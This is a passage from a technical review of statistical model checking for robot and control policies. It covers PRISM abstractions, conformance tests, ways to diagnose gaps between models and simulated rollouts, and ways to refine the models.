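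The study left out shifts between 0 and 2.45. It counted a batch as outside the model only if the 99% interval for its success rate lay entirely outside PRISM's range, given here as 0.5837 to 1. Smaller shifts could not be classified this way. They are the harder and more useful cases, because an engineer would want to know about a change that lowers the success rate from 1.00 to 0.80. The experiment does not show what the conformance would be for such a change.

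Even in the unshifted batches, the bound is loose. The robot succeeded in every run, while the lower bound PRISM computed for the probability of success from the same start was only 0.69. A robot that failed a quarter of the time would also satisfy this bound.

### How the size of the cells changes the result

The group repeated the analysis with cells of different sizes:

| Cell width | Cells | Lower bound on success | Median conformance |
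|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 144 | 0.036 | 0.464 |
| 0.8 | 225 | 0.067 | 0.450 |
| 0.75 | 256 | 0.695 | 0.314 |
| 0.5 | 576 | 0.9998 | 0.406 |

Large cells allow more possible behaviors in the model. A cell one unit wide is wider than the robot's longest step, so in the worst case the robot can stay in the same cell of the model for many steps. This does not explain why the bound rises tenfold as the cell width falls from 0.8 to 0.75, since both widths exceed the longest step. The cell borders may fit the goal area better at 0.75, but the study does not discuss the jump.

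Conformance rose from 0.314 to 0.406 at the last reduction in cell size, although the paper describes it as falling when the cells get smaller. A fall would make sense, because the same new data then has to cover more cells.

The bound of 0.9998 in the cell-size test is also hard to reconcile with the bounds in the main results, which range from 0.6909 to 0.8430 for the same cell width, property and confidence level. The paper does not give the start used in the cell-size test, and a start closer to the waypoint could have a higher bound. However, a different start in PRISM would not explain why conformance is 0.406 in that test but 0.65 to 0.78 in the main results, because it has no effect on conformance. The noise may be part of the explanation. A robot with less noise should have a higher bound, and the paper gives the variance in the training data once as a constant 0.5 and once as a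 range from 0.5 to 4.0.

The shift experiment gives a third figure for the unshifted system, 0.5837. A higher confidence level would widen the intervals, which would lower the bound and raise conformance, so it could explain both differences in that experiment. These explanations are guesses, but the code is public, and rerunning it could show why the figures differ. The simulation results can't show this, because 1,000 successes in 1,000 runs are compatible with all three lower bounds.

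### Coverage and overlap

Peper and colleagues also compared the model's transitions with those in simulated runs. Coverage, the share of these runs that the model could reproduce, was 100%. Overlap, or Jaccard similarity, was only about 0.2. This is the number of transitions that occur in both the model and the runs, divided by the number that occur in either. Since the model contains every transition in the runs, it must have roughly five transitions for each one that occurred.

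Coverage can expose missing transitions. For example, the printed algorithm for the robot's movement subtracts the new position from the old one, which would move the robot backwards. A program with this mistake would probably not have reached 100% coverage, which suggests that the mistake is only in the text. But a model that allowed moves from any cell to any other would also have full coverage, and its bound would be useless. Neither measure checks whether the probabilities are right.

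An overlap of 0.2 does not make the lower bound wrong, because extra transitions can only lower the bound or leave it unchanged. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* notes that its method for nonlinear systems can also add transitions that never occur in the data, because it enlarges the sets of possible successors. Some of the extra transitions may also be real but too rare to have appeared in the runs.

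### A learned policy on the mountain car

The second experiment does use a learned policy. In the mountain car benchmark, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough momentum to climb out. A vision network estimates the car's position from a noisy image. A deep Q-network then estimates the long-term value of pushing the car left, pushing it right, or doing nothing, and picks the action with the highest value.

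The model has 1,008 cells, 100 observations per cell and about 23,000 transitions, and took five minutes to build. Coverage was again 100%, and overlap was again about 0.2. PRISM computed a lower bound of 0.9991 on the probability of reaching the goal within 200 steps from each of two starts. In both, the car is already on the final slope and travelling at or near its top speed, so the bound does not cover the difficult part of the task. The study reports no simulated success rate to compare with the bound.

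Checking only the corners is also riskier with a neural network. Suppose the network pushes right at both ends of a bin of estimated positions but left in the middle. The corner check would find only pushes to the right, so the model would lack the transitions that follow a push to the left. PRISM's result might then not be a lower bound. Full coverage gives some reassurance, but only about situations that occurred in the simulated runs. Bacci and Parker's methods avoid the problem by bounding the network's output over the whole cell. They could replace the corner check but would need more computation.

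### From single cells to the whole model

The theorem behind the two-level guarantee requires the new system to lie inside the model's intervals in every cell at once. The median conformance across cells does not establish this, because almost half the cells could have a conformance of zero without changing the median. Peper and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem applies to their most conservative method, which uses the lowest conformance of any cell. They prefer the median because a few cells with little data would otherwise dominate the result, and they point out that the median reflects at least half of the cells.

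Even the worst cell's conformance is not a conservative enough estimate of the chance that every cell's probabilities lie inside the model's intervals. If two cells each have a conformance of 0.9 and their probabilities are independent, the chance that both lie inside the intervals is 0.81. The best batch from the same surroundings as the training data had a median conformance of 0.778, and every run in it succeeded. If those runs visited 100 cells, half of the cells had a conformance of at most 0.778. Under the same assumption of independence, the chance that all 100 fit is at most 0.778⁵⁰, or about four in a million.

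The original intervals have a similar problem. The method divides the allowed 5% error among the bins of each cell but not among the cells, so up to 29 of the 576 cells could be expected to have at least one wrong interval. Dividing the error among the cells as well would fix this but widen the intervals. The printed algorithm also creates intervals only for bins that occurred in the training data, so all other estimates are impossible in the model.

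A cell outside its intervals does not necessarily make the robot less safe. The robot may rarely visit the cell, or its estimates there may be better than the model allows. *Automated Experiment Design for Data-Efficient Verification of Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2017) checks the requirement more directly. It determines which transition probabilities would satisfy the requirement, then uses the data to compute the chance that the true ones are among them. In the two-door example, suppose the success probability must be at least 0.50. If we add one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure at each door to the original counts, the chance that the robot meets this requirement is about 77%. Errors that cancel do not matter here, because the calculation concerns only the overall success probability.

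Peper and colleagues concede that their models become large and slow to check, and that testing each cell separately takes a lot of data. They suggest using smaller cells only where necessary and concentrating the tests on the cells that most affect the result. They do not discuss the corner check or the conflicting bounds.

Another limitation is that the model, like the taxiing model, leaves out errors that persist through a run, and the conformance test may not reveal this. Suppose all the estimates erred to the left in half the runs and to the right in the other half. The frequencies in each cell could be the same as if the direction changed at random at every step, but a robot with a constant error may drift much further off course.

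Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, treat each run as a single observation instead. They use recorded runs to calculate limits on the estimation error that should hold at every step of a new run with a chosen confidence, even if the errors at different steps are related. They then compute every position that the robot could reach if the error stays within those limits. Ruchkin, a co-author of both studies, and his colleagues applied the method to the mountain car with a neural controller and to a small racing car with a conventional one. The method produces a region that should contain the car at each step, so it can support a claim of safety, but it does not give a success probability to compare with rollouts.

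## How is the cause of a discrepancy found?

Suppose the two-door chain predicts success with probability 0.53, and 1,000 new rollouts contain 698 successes. The gap of 0.168 is too large to be due to chance, but it could come from a mislabelled cell, too little data, a variable that the cells leave out, or a new version of the simulator. It helps to check first for mistakes in the comparison, then for faults in the model, and finally for changes in the system it describes.

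### Six checks in order

1. Make sure that both sides answer the same question. Convert each recorded rollout into its sequence of cells, apply the model checker's definition of success to that sequence, and compare the result with the simulator's verdict. A single run with two different verdicts reveals a mismatch in the labels, the time step or the time limit. The starting situations need a separate comparison, because the cells can hide a difference, such as a change in the share of aligned robots.
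2. Sample the abstraction itself. PRISM's built-in simulator can draw 10,000 random paths through the chain, which gives a margin of about 0.01. If the share of successful paths differs from the checker's answer by more than that, the fault is in the query, the solver's settings or a limit on the length of the paths. If the two agree, the arithmetic is probably right and the search moves on to the model.
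3. Look for missing data. List the cells that the new rollouts enter but the model lacks, and the transitions that rest on only a few observations. Then refit the model to a quarter, a half and all of the original data. If the prediction keeps moving towards the observed frequency, the model probably needs more data. If it settles at the wrong value, as the two-door chain does at 0.53, more data of the same kind will not help.
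4. Test for lost history. Sort the departures from a cell by the cell that came before it, and compare where they lead. If the frequencies differ by more than chance allows, the present cell leaves out something that affects the next one.
5. Look for different behaviour within a cell. Query the policy at many situations in the cell and record its actions. If it brakes in one half of the cell and accelerates in the other, one set of transition probabilities cannot describe both halves. If the action is the same everywhere, sort the departures by each concrete variable instead. Sorting by alignment would give pass rates of 0.9 and 0.5 at each door.
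6. Find out whether the simulator or the environment has changed. Rerun some old rollouts with the same policy file, starting situations and random seeds. If they no longer end the same way, someone may have updated the simulator, changed a physics setting or retrained the policy. Where exact repetition is impossible, compare the old and new transition frequencies, as Peper and colleagues do in their conformance test.

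Rare transitions matter most when a task has no time limit. Spork and colleagues give an example of three states whose transition probabilities can be arbitrarily close, but whose chances of ever reaching the goal are 0, 0.5 and 1. One missing transition can therefore completely change the computed chance of reaching the goal, however unlikely that transition is at each step.

Several faults can be present at once, so the engineer has to repeat the comparison after each correction.

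### How merging situations loses history

Merging the states of a Markov process into cells generally gives a process that is not Markov, unless all states in each cell behave alike. A cell leaves out part of the concrete situation, and the cells the robot visited earlier can provide evidence about the missing part, so they help predict the next cell even when the present one is known.

Suppose the two-door robot gets a second attempt if it fails at door 1, and the chain has a "retry" cell for robots about to make that attempt. An aligned robot still passes with probability 0.9 at every attempt, and a misaligned one with probability 0.5. If half of 2,000 robots start aligned and every count equals its expected value, the robots between the doors are as follows:

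| Passed door 1 on | Robots | Aligned | Pass door 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 1,400 | 900 (64%) | 1,060 (75.7%) |
| Second attempt | 340 | 90 (26%) | 206 (60.6%) |
| Either | 1,740 | 990 (57%) | 1,266 (72.8%) |

A robot that needed a second attempt is more likely to have been misaligned from the start, though the attempt itself does not make it less aligned. The chain uses 0.728 for all robots, whether or not they needed a second attempt. The difference between 75.7% and 60.6% is about five times its standard error, so the test for lost history is clearly positive. If the same percentages came from 200 rollouts, chance could explain the difference.

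The original two-door chain would pass this test because every robot between the doors came from the same cell. Only sorting the robots by alignment would expose the chain's problem.

The relevant history may also go back further than one cell, and the number of possible histories grows quickly with length. A model with 100 cells has up to 10,000 combinations of the two previous cells. *Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series* (2023) replaces the table of counts with a formal test of whether the past still helps to predict the next value once the present value is known, and gives a procedure for finding how many past steps matter. The test assumes that the series follows the same statistical pattern throughout, which is not true of a rollout that ends in success or failure. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) tests the same property in sequential decision-making,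 a setting closer to that of a robot policy.

### Bounds on the error from merging

Banse and colleagues analyse lost history with a transfer operator, which turns the distribution of concrete situations at one step into the distribution at the next. A Markov chain on cells also updates a distribution, but after every step it keeps only the total probability of each cell and spreads it over the cell in fixed proportions. In the original two-door chain, these proportions imply that 90 of every 140 robots between the doors (64%) are aligned. When 80% of robots start aligned, 720 of the 820 between the doors (88%) are actually aligned, but the chain's share stays fixed at 64%.

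The paper takes the fixed proportions from the system's long-run distribution. It measures the error by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For a chain without memory, the distance after k steps is at most the smaller of:

- D₀ + (mλδ + r) · (1 − λᵏ)/(1 − λ) · ‖v₀‖
- λᵏ · ‖v₀‖

Here λ, which is below 1, measures how slowly the effect of the starting situation fades. D₀ is the error from sorting the starting situations into cells. The factor ‖v₀‖ is at least 1 and increases as the start becomes less typical of the system's long-run behavior. mλδ + r is an upper bound on the error that each step adds, where δ measures how badly the cells represent the m slowest patterns of change and r accounts for the faster ones.

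The first bound grows with k because the errors of successive steps add up. The second shrinks because the system and the chain settle into the same long-run distribution. (The proof supports half of the added term in the first bound, so the printed version is valid but looser than necessary.)

The bounds can be too large to be useful. In the paper's example, the slower of two variables keeps 99.5% of its value at each step, so λ is 0.995. After 100 steps, the second bound is still at least 0.61. An added error of 0.01 per step would raise the first bound to at least 0.79. Banse and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds often exceed 1, the largest possible distance. The theorem also assumes a single long-run distribution. A robot whose runs end in either success or failure has one only if a new run begins whenever the last one ends.

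Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove a bound that needs no long-run distribution. If e is the largest difference between the one-step probabilities of any two situations in the same cell, the chain's error for any event within k steps is at most 1 − (1 − e)ᵏ, the same bound already used for comparing two chains. No smaller bound holds in general, because if one state never reaches the goal and another moves there with probability e at every step, their chances of reaching it within k steps differ by exactly this amount.

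With e = 0.01 and k = 50, the bound is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.395, so cells whose members are almost identical could still produce a gap of nearly 40 percentage points. The bound also does not identify which cell caused a gap. A gap of 0.10 after 50 steps shows only that a one-step probability somewhere in the model is off by at least 0.0021, and detecting an error that small could take about 200,000 visits to a cell.

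The bound works better over a few steps. In a weather model with 2,000 cells, Bian and Abate compute a probability of 0.3654 for two rainy days in a row within three days, and the exact probability is 0.3658. They give the maximum error as 0.003, although their theorem for choosing the cells justifies only a bound of 0.006.

They also show why it is not enough for each state in a cell to resemble its neighbours. A weaker condition from earlier work allows a long series of slightly different states to count as one group, and the probabilities of reaching a goal can then differ by 1 after only two steps. A clustering algorithm can produce such a group by merging one neighbour after another, so an engineer looking for differences within a cell should compare its most distant members.

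Such bounds are better suited to guarantees than to finding faults. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes using a bound either to make the requirement stricter by the size of the error or to add the error to the model as intervals. With the first method and a maximum error of 0.395, a robot that needs a success rate of 0.50 would have to reach 0.895 in the model.

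### Dividing the gap among the cells

The checker's own results can show which cells cause the gap. Let V(c) be the model's probability of success from cell c, with a value of 1 for success and 0 for failure. V changes as a rollout moves from cell to cell, and the changes add up to the difference between the last value and the first:

- V(end) − V(start) = Σ [V(next cell) − V(present cell)], summed over all steps

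Over many finished rollouts, the average of V(end) is the observed success rate, and the average of V(start) is the predicted rate. The left side then averages to the gap between them, and the right side divides that gap among the cells. Each cell contributes its number of visits per rollout times the average change in V on leaving it. If the cell's transition probabilities are right, this average change is zero apart from chance, because the checker computed V(c) as the average of V over the possible next cells, weighted by those probabilities. The sum is exact even if the real sequence of cells is not Markov.

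With 80% aligned starts, the calculation gives:

| Leaving | Visits per rollout | V before | Average V after | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before door 1 | 1.00 | 0.530 | 0.621 | 0.091 |
| Between the doors | 0.82 | 0.757 | 0.851 | 0.077 |
| Total | | | | 0.168 |

At door 1, 82% of the robots pass instead of the predicted 70%. Those that pass reach a cell with a V of 0.757, so the average V after door 1 is 0.82 × 0.757 = 0.621. At door 2, 85.1% pass instead of the predicted 75.7%. If the engineer corrected only door 1, the prediction would rise to 0.621, and the remaining gap would equal door 2's contribution of 0.077. With 1,000 test rollouts, each contribution has a margin of about 0.02, which does not include the sampling error of the chain itself.

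Contributions can also reveal errors that cancel each other. For the original mix of starts, the hand-set chain with pass probabilities of 0.60 and 0.883 has contributions of +0.088 at door 1 and −0.088 at door 2.

Errors caused by lost history can cancel within a single cell. In the example with a second attempt, the cell between the doors contributes nothing to the discrepancy overall, but sorting its departures by the previous cell gives +0.021 for robots that passed door 1 at the first attempt and −0.021 for the others.

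Timeouts need a separate entry. A run that reaches the simulator's time limit stops in a cell where V is between 0 and 1, and V drops to 0 if the simulator counts the run as a failure. If 12 of 1,000 runs stop in cells where V is 0.7, the time limit lowers the observed success rate by about 0.008 compared with the prediction. A cell missing from the model has no V. The engineer can assign it any value without changing the total, but the choice affects how much of the gap is attributed to the neighbouring cells.

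In a model with thousands of cells, this ranking shows where to look first for missing data, lost history or different behaviour within a cell. The worst cells should be confirmed with new rollouts before anyone changes the model.

### Replaying a counterexample

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement*, automate part of the search for cases where a model violates a safety requirement. They tested their method, LAR, on benchmark models and a simulated water-treatment plant, not on learned robot policies. It works as follows:

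1. LAR fits a Markov chain to recorded runs, and PRISM computes the probability of reaching a bad state.
2. If this exceeds the permitted limit, LAR collects a counterexample, the smallest set of paths to the bad state whose total probability is above the limit.
3. It runs the system again and counts how often these paths occur. A sequential probability ratio test decides whether their real probability is above the limit. If it is, LAR reports a violation.
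4. If it is not, the counterexample is spurious. LAR then finds the transition whose probability in the model exceeds its observed frequency by the most.
5. It trains a classifier to separate the situations that led to this transition from those that did not. The result shows which variables the cell should have included, and LAR uses it to split the cell.

Suppose the two-door robot is required to fail with a probability of at most 0.40. The fitted chain gives 0.47, with 0.30 from failing at door 1 and 0.17 from failing at door 2. When 80% of starts are aligned, only 30.2% of new rollouts follow either failure path. This is below the limit, so the counterexample is spurious. At door 1, the model's failure probability is 0.30 and the observed frequency is 0.18. Among runs that reach door 2, they are 0.243 and 0.149. LAR would examine door 1 first because it has the larger contribution in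 the table above.

The classifier would be less successful. Of 1,000 robots, 820 pass door 1, so a rule that labels every robot "passes" is right 82% of the time, which meets the 80% accuracy that Wang and colleagues require. Adding alignment to the rule would not make it more accurate, because half of the misaligned robots also pass. LAR assumes that a system whose variables are all visible always behaves the same way from the same sequence of values. When outcomes are random, comparing the pass rates of 0.9 and 0.5 is more informative than separating passes from failures.

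Wang and colleagues also argue that a spurious path must contain a transition that the model makes too likely. This is not always true when the error comes from lost history. For the point moving round a circle, a fitted chain has the right frequency for each transition between the two regions, but it allows the impossible move to the second region and straight back. Replaying this path would show that it is spurious, but comparing single transitions would not reveal the cause.

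The experiments include an extreme case of coarse cells, which recorded only whether the system was in a bad state. The chains fitted to these cells gave a probability of 1 of reaching a bad state in all 13 configurations, although the true values ranged from 0.09 to 0.64. One of the systems is a protocol for anonymous web browsing that stops after a fixed number of rounds. The coarse chain doesn't track the rounds and can enter the bad state at any step, so it eventually does. The classifier picked out two of the 32 variables, including one that counts the rounds. The refined chain had a state in which the protocol was finished, and the predicted probability fell below the limit.

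| System | True probability | Coarse chain | After LAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity protocol, smallest version | 0.146 | 1 | 0.155 |
| Water tank runs too low, second version | 0.139 | 1 | 0.141 |
| Water tank runs too low, third version | 0.333 | 1 | 0.227 |

The true values for the water tank are estimates from long simulations. In the last row, the final model underestimates the risk by about a third. LAR did not detect this because it replays paths only when the predicted risk is above the limit, and accepts the model as soon as the prediction falls below it. A safety engineer would also need to replay runs that failed in the simulator and check their probability in the model.

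### A handover robot with three sets of results

Webster and colleagues' study of a handover robot, BERT 2, gives an example of such a search. The robot runs hand-written control code. It picks up an object, holds it out to a person and lets go if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, pulling on it and touching it. One requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed in a factory, or at least 60% in a research laboratory.

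The group compared a PRISM model, a simulation in the physics simulator Gazebo and tests with the physical robot. When the results disagreed, they looked for a mistake in a model, in the wording of a requirement or in a tool, then corrected it and compared again. They call this corroborative verification and validation. The success rates changed as follows:

| Version | Success rate | What was wrong or missing |
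|---|---|---|
| First PRISM model | 0.999995 | The robot could not drop the object |
| First simulation | 80 of 100 | Drops were too common, and sensor failures were missing |
| Physical tests | 88 of 100 | |
| Adjusted simulation | 439 of 500 | |
| PRISM with measured sensor errors | 0.999995 | Each error rate applied to a single reading instead of a whole handover |
| PRISM with one reading per handover | 0.900 | Drops were still missing |
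| PRISM with drops | 0.882 | A software crash was missing |
| PRISM with drops and the crash | 0.880 | |

The first disagreement arose because the robot sometimes dropped the object in the simulation, an event missing from the PRISM model. The program that judged success also needed a correction. It started checking only when the sensors gave the signal to let go, so it missed earlier drops. The new version started checking when the robot grasped the object.

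The simulator was wrong too. The robot dropped the object in 20% of simulated runs, but in only 3 of 100 separate grasping tests with the physical robot. In the tests with people, it dropped the object 2 times, failed to sense pressure 7 times and failed to sense the hand's location 3 times. The error was obvious from the individual causes of failure, but someone comparing only the overall success rates could have missed it, because chance could explain the difference between 80 out of 100 in simulation and 88 out of 100 with people.

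To correct the simulator, Webster and colleagues used more realistic values for weight, materials and joint limits. They also made the simulated tracking system lose the object in 3.1% of readings and lowered the weakest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1. One of 500 runs of the adjusted simulation then exposed a new fault, in which the control program crashed while waiting for the software that plans the robot's movements.

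The PRISM model still gave a success rate of nearly 1 after the group replaced its guesses with the measured sensor error rates. The model allowed repeated readings until the robot ran out of time, and treated each reading as a new chance to succeed. But the measured rates were for whole handovers. The robot missed the pressure when people pulled too gently, and someone who pulls too gently will probably do so for the whole attempt. The model didn't carry that information from one reading to the next. When the model was limited to one reading per handover, the success rate became 0.929 × 0.969, or 0.900.

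The final figures of 88.0% for PRISM, 87.8% for the simulation and 88% for the physical robot agree closely, in large part because Webster and colleagues adjusted both models to the failure rates from the same 100 physical tests. The last correction to the PRISM model added a crash that never occurred in those tests, which lowered its result from 88.2% to 88.0%. The group summarises the three results as 87.9% ± 0.1%, which describes only the spread between the methods. The physical tests alone have a 95% interval from about 80% to 94%. A new set of physical handovers would have been a better test of the corrected models.

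The methods' results still differed for another requirement, that the robot should hand over the object if the person is ready. The robot met it in 88 of 98 physical tests and in all 446 simulated runs that tested it, while PRISM gave a probability of 0.880. In the physical tests, observers judged whether the person was ready. The simulation counted a person as ready only if the sensors had detected it, so a sensor failure could never count as a violation. Webster and colleagues identified this difference in wording but did not correct it.

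## How can a discrepancy be reduced?

Correcting a wrong label or a mismatched time limit takes little more than a rerun. Faults in the model take more work to repair, and a repair for one cause of the discrepancy usually does not fix another.

| Cause | Repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The cells leave out a variable | Record the variable | More cells, with less data in each |
| The policy switches action within a cell | Split the cell, or retrain the policy | More cells, or a different policy |
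| Earlier cells affect the next step | Add memory | Many more states |
| Too few visits to a cell | Aim new rollouts at it | Simulation time |
| Correct but loose bounds | Describe the uncertainty more precisely | More computation or stronger assumptions |
| A changed simulator | Collect new data | The old data |

### Recording the missing variable

With 80% aligned starts, the two-door chain predicted 0.53 and the true success rate was 0.698. If the simulator logs each robot's alignment, the engineer can relabel the original 200 rollouts without running any new ones. The two unfinished cells become four:

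| Cell | Attempts | Passes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before door 1, aligned | 100 | 90 | 0.9 |
| Before door 1, misaligned | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Between the doors, aligned | 90 | 81 | 0.9 |
| Between the doors, misaligned | 50 | 25 | 0.5 |

The chance of success is now 0.81 from an aligned start and 0.25 from a misaligned one. If 80% of starts are aligned, the average is 0.698, which is the correct value. The engineer has to supply the 80% figure, which the old chain could not represent.

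Splitting only one of the two cells would not be enough. If the engineer splits only the cell between the doors, the prediction stays at 0.53, because robots in the chain still enter the two new cells in their original proportions. Splitting only the cell before door 1 raises the prediction to 0.621.

Splitting a cell leaves less data for each new cell. For misaligned robots at door 2, 25 passes in 50 attempts give a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.64. The merged cell's interval was about half as wide, from 0.68 to 0.83, but it described a mixture of aligned and misaligned robots. The overall prediction is about as precise as before, with a margin of about 0.064 compared with 0.069 for the old chain. An interval chain loses more precision, because the checker combines the worst ends of all the ranges. Each further yes-or-no variable doubles the number of cells again.

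### Choosing which cells to split

In a model with thousands of cells, a good start is to rank the cells by their contribution to the gap, described in the previous section, and refine the highest-ranked ones first. The ranking does not identify the missing variable, and the two-door example shows that the same variable may have to be added to several cells at once.

Another rule is to split wherever the policy's action varies. Bacci and Parker's programs keep splitting until the network picks a single action throughout each piece. In *Trainify*, Jin, Tian and colleagues say this takes a lot of computation, because the network's output must be bounded repeatedly, and that it only works for certain types and sizes of network. Querying the policy at many points and splitting where the action changes takes less computation but gives no guarantee. Neither method would separate aligned from misaligned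 robots if the policy acts the same way in both cases.

Evangelidis, Vázquez and Gerasimou (2026), in *Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement*, use the spread of values instead. Their program, SHARP, divides a block of states further if the highest and lowest reachability probabilities in it differ by more than a threshold. SHARP does this to speed up calculations on an MDP whose states it never merges, but an engineer could apply the rule to cells by starting rollouts from several situations in a cell and comparing the success rates. Before door 1 these are 0.81 and 0.25, so that cell would be an obvious candidate for division. The rule requires many rollouts per cell, but it ignores differences that don't affect the result.

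In an interval model, the engineer can split the cells with the widest ranges, but should first find out why those ranges are wide. In the earlier example, 130 of 200 sets of possible successors lie inside the target cell and another 20 lie partly inside, which gives bounds of 0.65 and 0.75. Smaller cells reduce the gap between the bounds, because it comes from the size of the sets. However, they also widen the confidence margin around each bound unless the engineer collects more data, because that margin depends on the number of samples.

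Which variables a cell is split along also affects the size of the model. Halving a cell along all four variables of a cart and pole produces 16 smaller cells. Trainify, which alternates between training and verifying a policy, splits cells only along the variables that appear in the requirement. If a car has to reach a certain position, Trainify halves the range of positions but does not split the range of speeds. This keeps the model small, but Trainify would never find the fault in the two-door chain, because the requirement there does not mention alignment.

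### Adding memory

If the simulator does not record the missing variable, the engineer can sometimes use earlier cells instead. Each state of a memory-2 Markov model pairs the previous cell with the current one, and the engineer counts transitions between these pairs. For the point that moves round a circle, the model then has a separate state for "in the second region, just arrived from the first". That state has no transition back to the first region, so the model no longer contains the impossible path.

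Banse and colleagues (2022) lengthen the model's memory one step at a time and stop when the model hardly changes. They measure the change by the probability of sequences that one model allows and the other rules out. They tested this on a point that turns round a circle by a fixed angle, and on a point in the plane that, with equal probability, either rotates by 30 degrees or stretches in one direction and shrinks in the other. In both systems, the distance between successive models shrank along with the distance to a reference model with a long memory. Only the distance between successive models is practical to compute in an application, so it could serve as a rough guide to the other. They assume that the transition probabilities contain no sampling error, and leave verification with these models to later work.

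Their measure also does not capture differences in probability. In the two-door example with a second attempt, a chain with memory has two pass rates for door 2, while a chain without memory has a single rate for all robots. Both chains allow the same sequences, so the distance between them is zero.

Lengthening every history takes a lot of computation because the number of possible histories grows so quickly. *Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems via a Cantor-Kantorovich metric* (Banse, Romao and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that lengthens only the histories that change the chain most. The algorithm starts with one state per cell. In each round, it tries a longer history for each state in turn, builds the resulting chain from sampled runs, and keeps the version that differs most from the current chain.

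The measure of difference is now a Kantorovich distance between probability distributions over sequences of cells. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability between sequences, where work is the amount moved times the distance between the sequences. That distance is 1 if the sequences differ from the beginning and halves with each step they share before differing, so early differences weigh most. For the two chains with a second attempt, the Kantorovich distance is about 0.008 instead of zero.

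The test case was an electron in an electric and magnetic field, described by two position and two velocity variables. It involved no learned policy. The aim was to estimate the share of starting situations from which the electron avoids a square obstacle for up to eight steps. A model with 15 states always came closer to the true share than a regular grid of 81 cells, and at one setting a model with 31 states matched the true share throughout.

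The sequences in this experiment run forwards in time, so each state groups the situations that will visit the same cells next. This makes sense for an electron whose future follows from its present. A robot in random surroundings can have several futures from the same situation, so the engineer would have to extend the sequences into the past. Banse and colleagues mention this variant but do not test it.

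Either kind of memory helps only if the cells reveal the hidden variable. Robots in front of door 1 have no history yet. In the original two-door chain, all robots between the doors also came from the same cell, so memory changes nothing. With a second attempt, memory corrects the pass rates at door 2, but the chain still contains no information about how many robots start aligned. When 80% of robots start aligned, the true success rate is 0.788, but the chains with and without memory both predict 0.633. The convergence theorem in the 2022 paper excludes this situation by assuming that two runs with the same sequence of cells always get closer together. That assumption fails here because an aligned and a misaligned robot can both pass both doors and remain as different as they were at the start.

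### Collecting data where it is scarce

More rollouts reduce the sampling error, with diminishing returns. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) reports guarantees for a pendulum whose controller comes from an interval MDP with 40,000 cells and three actions. The lower bound on the probability of success was 0.35 with 1,000 samples for each cell and action, 0.78 with 5,000, and 0.89 with 25,000. The last of these took 3 billion simulated transitions in total.

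Spreading samples evenly wastes many of them. Suppose a robot skids in one rollout out of 1,000 and fails to recover from one skid in ten. An engineer would need about 200,000 ordinary rollouts to see 200 skids. If the engineer instead saves the situations in which skids began and resumes from them 200 times with fresh randomness, about 20 of those runs will end in failure. Resuming from saved situations is a poor way to test a model, but it preserves the original mix of situations, which is usually the right mix for estimating transitions. The engineer still needs a reasonable variety of saved skids, because 200 runs from a single skid would mostly measure the chance of recovering from that skid.

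When the model leaves choices open, such as how a pedestrian behaves, it can guide data collection. The engineer first runs the policy among pedestrians who move at random and builds an MDP from the records. The model checker then computes which pedestrian behaviour is most likely to cause a collision. The engineer uses that behaviour in the next batch of runs, mixed with random choices so that the runs still reach unfamiliar situations. The engineer then rebuilds the model from all the data and repeats the process. The share of random choices falls each round, and the process ends when the computed behaviour stops changing much.

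The model may still be inaccurate, so the model checker's last probability is not the final result. The engineer runs the computed behaviour in the simulator many times and counts the collisions. Apart from sampling error, the collision frequency is a lower bound on the worst-case collision probability, since another behaviour could be worse. *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (Shijubo et al., 2023) describes a related loop for systems with random behaviour, which learns a model, derives a candidate violation from it, and validates both against the real system.

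Steered runs also change the mix of situations within a cell. If a cell merges situations that lead to different outcomes, the new counts may describe the robot accurately among hostile pedestrians but not among ordinary ones.

### Tightening loose bounds

A lower bound of 0.35 on the success probability of a controller that nearly always succeeds is correct, but the engineer may still want a tighter one. Set-valued MDPs, which Gracia and Lahijanian compared with interval MDPs, and the factored models of Nazeri and colleagues are two ways to get one.

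An ordinary interval MDP has one probability range for each full cell that the system might enter next. A factored model has separate ranges for the next position and the next speed, and multiplies the probabilities. Suppose a box of possible successors straddles two slices of position but lies within one slice of speed. The box does not fit inside any full cell, so it adds nothing to the ordinary model's lower bounds, but the factored model still counts it towards the lower bound for that slice of speed. A factored model also has fewer probabilities to estimate, so each gets a larger share of the allowed error.

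With k slices for each of n variables, the number of stored probabilities falls by a factor of kⁿ⁻¹/n. For a robot with four variables and 30 slices each, that would be 6,750. The measured saving was a factor of about 24, from 80 gigabytes to 3.4, because both programs already left out many of the entries. The lower bounds on success improved as well:

| Task | Samples per cell and action | Interval MDP | Factored model |
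|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1,000 | 0.350 | 0.494 |
| Pendulum | 25,000 | 0.893 | 0.908 |
| Wheeled robot, three variables | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.268 |
| Wheeled robot, three variables | 25,000 | 0.861 | 0.922 |
| Robot on a plane, four variables | 25,000 | Out of memory | 0.868 |

The gain is largest when data are scarce. All these controllers come from the abstraction. The evaluation compares bounds, computing time and memory, but does not include simulated success rates.

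The method requires the random disturbances of the different variables to be independent. If one gust of wind both shifts a robot sideways and turns it, multiplying the probabilities gives the wrong result. For example, if two events each have probability 0.5 and always occur together, their joint probability is 0.5, but the factored model would use 0.25. The method also needs a known Lipschitz constant for each variable, so it can't handle a learned policy that switches abruptly between actions inside a cell.

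### Changing the policy to fit the model

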